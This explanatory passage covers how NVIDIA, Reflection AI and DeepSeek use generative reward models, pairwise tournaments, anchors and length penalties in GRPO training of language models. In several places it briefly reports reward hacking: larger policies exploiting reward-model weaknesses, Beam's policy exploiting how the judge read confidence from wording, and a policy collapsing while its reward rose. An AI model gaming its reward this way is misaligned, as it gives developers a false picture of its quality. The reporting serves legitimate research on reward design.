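NVIDIA trained Qwen3-235B, an open model far larger than the policy, to act as a generative reward model. It reads the conversation and two responses, describes the strengths and weaknesses of each response, and then gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5. It also gives a ranking score from 1 (the first response is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). The ranking scale has no midpoint, so the model must rank one response above the other even if their helpfulness scores are equal.

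The training data came from NVIDIA's HelpSteer3, people's votes on a chatbot-ranking site, and synthetic safety examples. GRPO trained the judge with the reward

$$R = -10\, I_{\text{format}} - |P_1 - G_1| - |P_2 - G_2| - |P_r - G_r|$$

$P_1$, $P_2$ and $P_r$ are the judge's two helpfulness scores and its ranking score, and $G_1$, $G_2$ and $G_r$ are the corresponding labels in the data. $I_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the judge breaks the required output format and 0 otherwise.

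Suppose the labels for two answers to the pen question are 5, 4 and 3, and the judge gives 5, 3 and 2. Its reward is 0 − 1 − 1 = −2. A perfect verdict gets 0, and the worst possible numbers lose 13 points, so the penalty for breaking the format is nearly as large as the penalty for getting everything wrong.

Unlike the usual reward for picking the right response, this one also penalises a judge for calling a slight preference a strong one. It still doesn't depend on the quality of the written critique.

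### Sixteen responses in a circle

During preference training, the policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt. NVIDIA arranged them in a circle and had the judge compare each one with the next, which took 16 calls instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. Each response appeared in two comparisons, once first and once second, which reduced the effect of any bias towards one position.

If the helpfulness scores $s_i$ and $s_j$ differ, the training code uses them as they are and ignores the ranking score $s_r$. If they are equal, the ranking score breaks the tie:

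$$s_i \leftarrow s_i + (3.5 - s_r), \qquad s_j \leftarrow s_j + (s_r - 3.5)$$

A response's base reward is the average of its scores from its two comparisons. The circle depends on these scores. If the judge only named a winner, each response would have zero, one or two wins, so the 16 responses could receive only three different rewards.

Four answers to the pen question illustrate how a judgement passes through these steps. A gives the right price with working, and C gives only the price. B gets the first step right and the second wrong. F, "12 + 3 = 15, 15 × 2 = 30", is wrong from the start. In this example, the order around the circle is A, C, B, F.

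| Comparison | Helpfulness scores | Ranking score | Scores after any tie-break |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then C | 4 and 4 | 3 | 4.5 and 3.5 |
| C, then B | 4 and 2 | 2 | 4 and 2 |
| B, then F | 3 and 1 | 2 | 3 and 1 |
| F, then A | 1 and 5 | 6 | 1 and 5 |

The four base rewards have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.40. Ignoring the length adjustments described below, GRPO gives these advantages:

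| Response | Two scores | Base reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5 and 5 | 4.75 | 1.25 |
| C | 3.5 and 4 | 3.75 | 0.53 |
| B | 2 and 3 | 2.50 | −0.36 |
| F | 1 and 1 | 1.00 | −1.43 |

The tie-break is fairly coarse. It turned a slight preference for A into a one-point gap, the same as the difference between a 5 and a 4. If the judge had given equal scores but a ranking of 1, the gap would have been five points.

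A response's score also depends on its neighbours. B scored 2 next to the correct answer C, but 3 next to the hopeless F. If it had stood between A and C, it might have scored 2 both times. Bansal and colleagues found the same kind of effect when annotators saw a second response while scoring the first.

The table follows the judgement from the data to the policy.

| Stage | Feedback present | Information lost |
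|---|---|---|
| Labels for training the judge | Point-wise scores and a pair-wise ranking | Most of the annotators' reasons |
| The judge's verdict | A written critique, two point-wise scores and a pair-wise ranking | The critique, which the training code doesn't use |
| Tie-break | Two point-wise scores | The ranking, unless the scores are equal |
| Averaging | One point-wise score per response | The opponents, and whether the two scores agreed |
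| GRPO advantage | A score relative to the group | How good the group is as a whole |
| Policy update | The same number for every token | Where the response went right or wrong |

B's correct first step, for example, gets the same −0.36 as its wrong digit.

### Keeping the responses short

When NVIDIA trained with the base reward alone, responses quickly became longer. Most of the growth was in the reasoning before the answer, which the judge doesn't see. The company doesn't regard this as reward hacking, because models can earn better rewards by thinking for longer, but chat prompts seldom need so much thought. It therefore adjusted the reward for length:

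$$w_i = 1 - \frac{\ell_i - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}, \qquad R_i = R_i^{\text{base}} + 0.5\,\big(w_i^{\text{think}} - \bar w^{\text{think}}\big) + 0.5\,\big(w_i^{\text{answer}} - \bar w^{\text{answer}}\big)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the length of response $i$'s reasoning or answer, and $\bar w$ is the group's average weight. The length adjustment is 0.5 higher for the shortest answer in a group than for the longest, and the same applies to the reasoning. If a response's base reward is in the top fifth of the group, it gets another 0.5 for having the shortest reasoning and another 0.5 for having the shortest answer.

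If A, B and F are equally long and C is shorter, C gains 0.375 and the others lose 0.125 each. A's lead over C falls from 1 point to 0.5. If the lengths of their reasoning follow the same pattern, the lead disappears. Preferences about length can therefore cancel a preference for showing the working, particularly when the judge's scores are close. NVIDIA reports that verbosity fell by 30% during training with no loss of accuracy.

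### From a circle to a fixed opponent

NVIDIA kept changing this recipe in 2026. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), it trained a reward model to follow written principles, which let the developers guide behaviour on subjects such as safety and the model's identity. They used this reward model alongside automatic checks throughout the main reinforcement learning stage, then again in a final stage dedicated to it.

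*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that larger policies were more likely to exploit weaknesses in the reward model, so its developers built a larger judge and trained it on more data. If a prompt comes with several principles, the judge gives two scores and a ranking for each principle, then an overall verdict. Only the overall scores are used to train the policy.

NVIDIA went back to comparing all 120 pairs for another 30-billion-parameter model, released in March 2026, because it wanted high-quality training signals. Each response was compared with all 15 others, so its reward depended much less on which neighbours it had. With 128 prompts per step, this meant 15,360 comparisons per step instead of 2,048, which was practical partly because the stage lasted only about 30 steps.

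Other researchers have looked for a compromise. *ArenaRL* (2026) uses the all-pairs ranking as the gold standard for testing tournaments with fewer comparisons, but describes it as impractical for training with large groups. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) compares each new response with the best, worst and median of those already finished. This requires about three comparisons per response, and judging can start before the slowest response is complete.

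NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes two further changes for the October 2026 model Nemotron 3.5 Super. The judge compares every response with a fixed answer from Gemma 4 31B-it, an open Google model. The reward is the average of the judge's scores on separate rubrics instead of one overall score. NVIDIA doesn't explain either choice.

Using a fixed opponent needs no more calls than the circle. Every response to a prompt is compared with the same opponent, so B would no longer benefit from being placed next to F. The judge can also score a response without waiting for its neighbours. However, scores may bunch near the top once the policy regularly beats Gemma.

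Averaging several rubric scores should produce fewer ties, since the average of five rubric scores from 1 to 5 moves in steps of 0.2. But averaging can hide a serious fault, as in the sodium bicarbonate example.

The results don't show whether these changes helped. On NVIDIA's own chat benchmark, which another model judges, Nemotron 3.5 Super had a win rate of 52.7%, against 34.3% for Ultra, which has more than four times as many parameters. But people's votes on Text Arena gave the two models similar ratings, 1420 for Super and 1426 for Ultra, with margins of error of 12 and 7 points. The models also differ in many ways besides these changes.

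NVIDIA still uses a circle to choose among several finished attempts at an agent task. It places the attempts around the circle in random order, and a judge compares neighbours, then compares the leaders with the rest. In each comparison the judge grades both attempts on a 20-level scale, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts the two grades into a probability that one is better. This turns point-wise grades into pair-wise preferences, the reverse of what happens in training. Choosing among five attempts this way raised accuracy on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, from 62.7% to 71.9%.

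### Beam tests three reward formats

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open 501-billion-parameter model released in November 2026. To make the model more helpful in conversation, Reflection AI also compared the policy's responses with a fixed response, which it calls an anchor. The prompts were opening messages from public conversations, mostly requests for general knowledge or advice.

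Several models wrote candidate anchors for each prompt. The developers went through the candidates in a fixed order of priority and kept the first that passed checks for accuracy and up-to-date information. They dropped the 2.6% of prompts for which no candidate passed. Anchors that were too easy to beat gave rewards close to the maximum from the start, and even anchors from mid-sized models stopped being useful by the end of training.

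The judge compared the policy's answer with the anchor on nine attributes, including correctness, coverage, focus and tone. It gave one of five verdicts, from strongly against the answer to strongly in its favour, and the training code converted the verdict to a reward between 0 and 1. The anchor appeared in the same position in every comparison for a given prompt, so a constant position bias cancels within the GRPO group.

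Reflection AI reports that these pair-wise verdicts worked better than two alternatives:

- **Point-wise scores** squeezed each group of responses into about a quarter of the reward range.
- **Preference logits**, which are the judge's internal scores for its possible verdicts, saturated during training. Responses earned almost the maximum reward for a marginal improvement or none at all.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which stretches the narrow range of the point-wise scores again. The narrow range still matters if the judge's random errors don't shrink along with it, or if the reward has other terms of a fixed size, such as Beam's penalty for long answers. A penalty of 0.1 is 10% of a range from 0 to 1, but 40% of a range only 0.25 wide.

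Preference logits, like RLBFF's scores, measure confidence. If a judge is 98% sure that a response is slightly better than the anchor, a reward based on logits is close to 1. On a five-level scale, a verdict of "slightly better" is one level above neutral and would give a reward of 0.75 if the levels are evenly spaced.

Human judgements were the standard for the reward model. Every two weeks, annotators rated responses from the latest versions of Beam on the nine attributes and compared them with an anchor. Five people judged each pair, and the label was the average of the three closest judgements. Coverage influenced people's preferences most early on, but focus became more important as the model improved. A judge that matches people's preferences at the start of training may therefore need recalibrating later.

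### How far Beam's result generalises

The finished model beat GLM-5.2, a leading open model, in 56.3% of comparisons by human raters. This supports the recipe as a whole but is only weak evidence for the reward format, because Reflection AI had also introduced stronger judges and anchors and fixed several ways of gaming the reward. Reflection AI describes how the other two formats failed but doesn't give scores for policies trained on them.

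Other evidence partly supports this. *MatrixReward* (2026) compares responses on each rubric criterion, and its policies averaged 63.0 on four benchmarks, compared with 57.9 for a version that scored each response separately. But Liu and Wang's ReVeR, which scores responses separately, trained a better policy than two pair-wise rubric models did. The judge and its instructions probably matter at least as much as the format.

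Point-wise judges are also practical because they need no anchor or tournament, and developers may not have to collect ratings to train them. *IRPM* (2026) trains a judge on pair-wise preferences, which are cheaper to obtain, and then has it score responses one at a time.

Measuring which judge agrees more often with human labels isn't enough to settle the question. *R-Align* (2026) tested two generative reward models with almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks, such as 74.1% and 74.7% on HelpSteer3. A policy trained with the second collapsed even as its reward kept rising, while one trained with the first did not. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) also finds that the most accurate judge on a fixed test may not be the best one for training. Beam's result is a good reason to try pair-wise verdicts, but for another model, a short training run with each format would be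 stronger evidence.

Reflection AI used other formats elsewhere in the recipe. On prompts with an average of about 22 explicit requirements, a response earned 1 if it met all of them and 0 otherwise. This produced fully correct responses more often than averaging the criteria or giving partial credit. The result contrasts with Nemotron 3.5's averages, but the tasks differ. A missed requirement can make a document unusable, while a slightly dull chat response may still be helpful.

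For factual questions, Beam received a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong answer. Declining therefore has a higher expected reward than answering when the answer is less than 50% likely to be right. The developers had first tried five levels, with separate rewards for confident and hedged answers. They went back to three levels because the policy learned to exploit how the judge inferred confidence from wording.

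### DeepSeek-V4 assigns feedback by task

For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek (2026) trained a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics, coding, work as an agent and instruction following. Each specialist went through supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO. A final stage combined the specialists into a single model.

| Stage | Where it applies | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist training | Tasks that are easy to check | Fixed rules or test cases |
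| Specialist training | Tasks that are hard to check | Scores from a generative reward model guided by rubrics |
| Combining the specialists | All fields | Token-wise signals from more than ten teachers |

For tasks that are hard to check, DeepSeek stopped using conventional reward models that output only a number. Instead, the policy acts as the judge, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its other skills. DeepSeek says this gives robust scores and needs only a small, varied set of human annotations. But because the judge and the policy share weights, the judge may fail to recognize some of the policy's errors.

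The final stage replaces the mixed reinforcement learning used for the previous version, DeepSeek-V3.2. The student writes responses, and the relevant specialist supplies the on-policy distillation signal for each token. A preference about a whole response can therefore help train a specialist and then reach the final model as thousands of token-level signals. Beam and Nemotron 3.5 Super use similar stages to combine their specialists.

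DeepSeek compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. Scoring only the token the student wrote would use fewer computing resources, but DeepSeek avoids this because it gives noisy updates and often makes training unstable.

NVIDIA kept the cheaper scores for Nemotron 3.5 Super and limited the damage in another way. In the second of two distillation stages, it replaced the teacher's probabilities with a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% student. In the earlier pen example, the student gave the wrong "6" a probability of 0.625 and the teacher gave it 0.01, so its score was −4.14. With the mixture, the score is

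$$\log\frac{0.2 \times 0.01 + 0.8 \times 0.625}{0.625} \approx -0.22$$

The score can never fall below $\log 0.8$, or about −0.22, however low a probability the teacher assigns to the token. The mixture also shrinks positive scores, and the score for the correct "8" falls from 0.97 to 0.28. The student moves towards the teacher more slowly, but a single token to which the teacher assigns a very low probability can no longer dominate the update.
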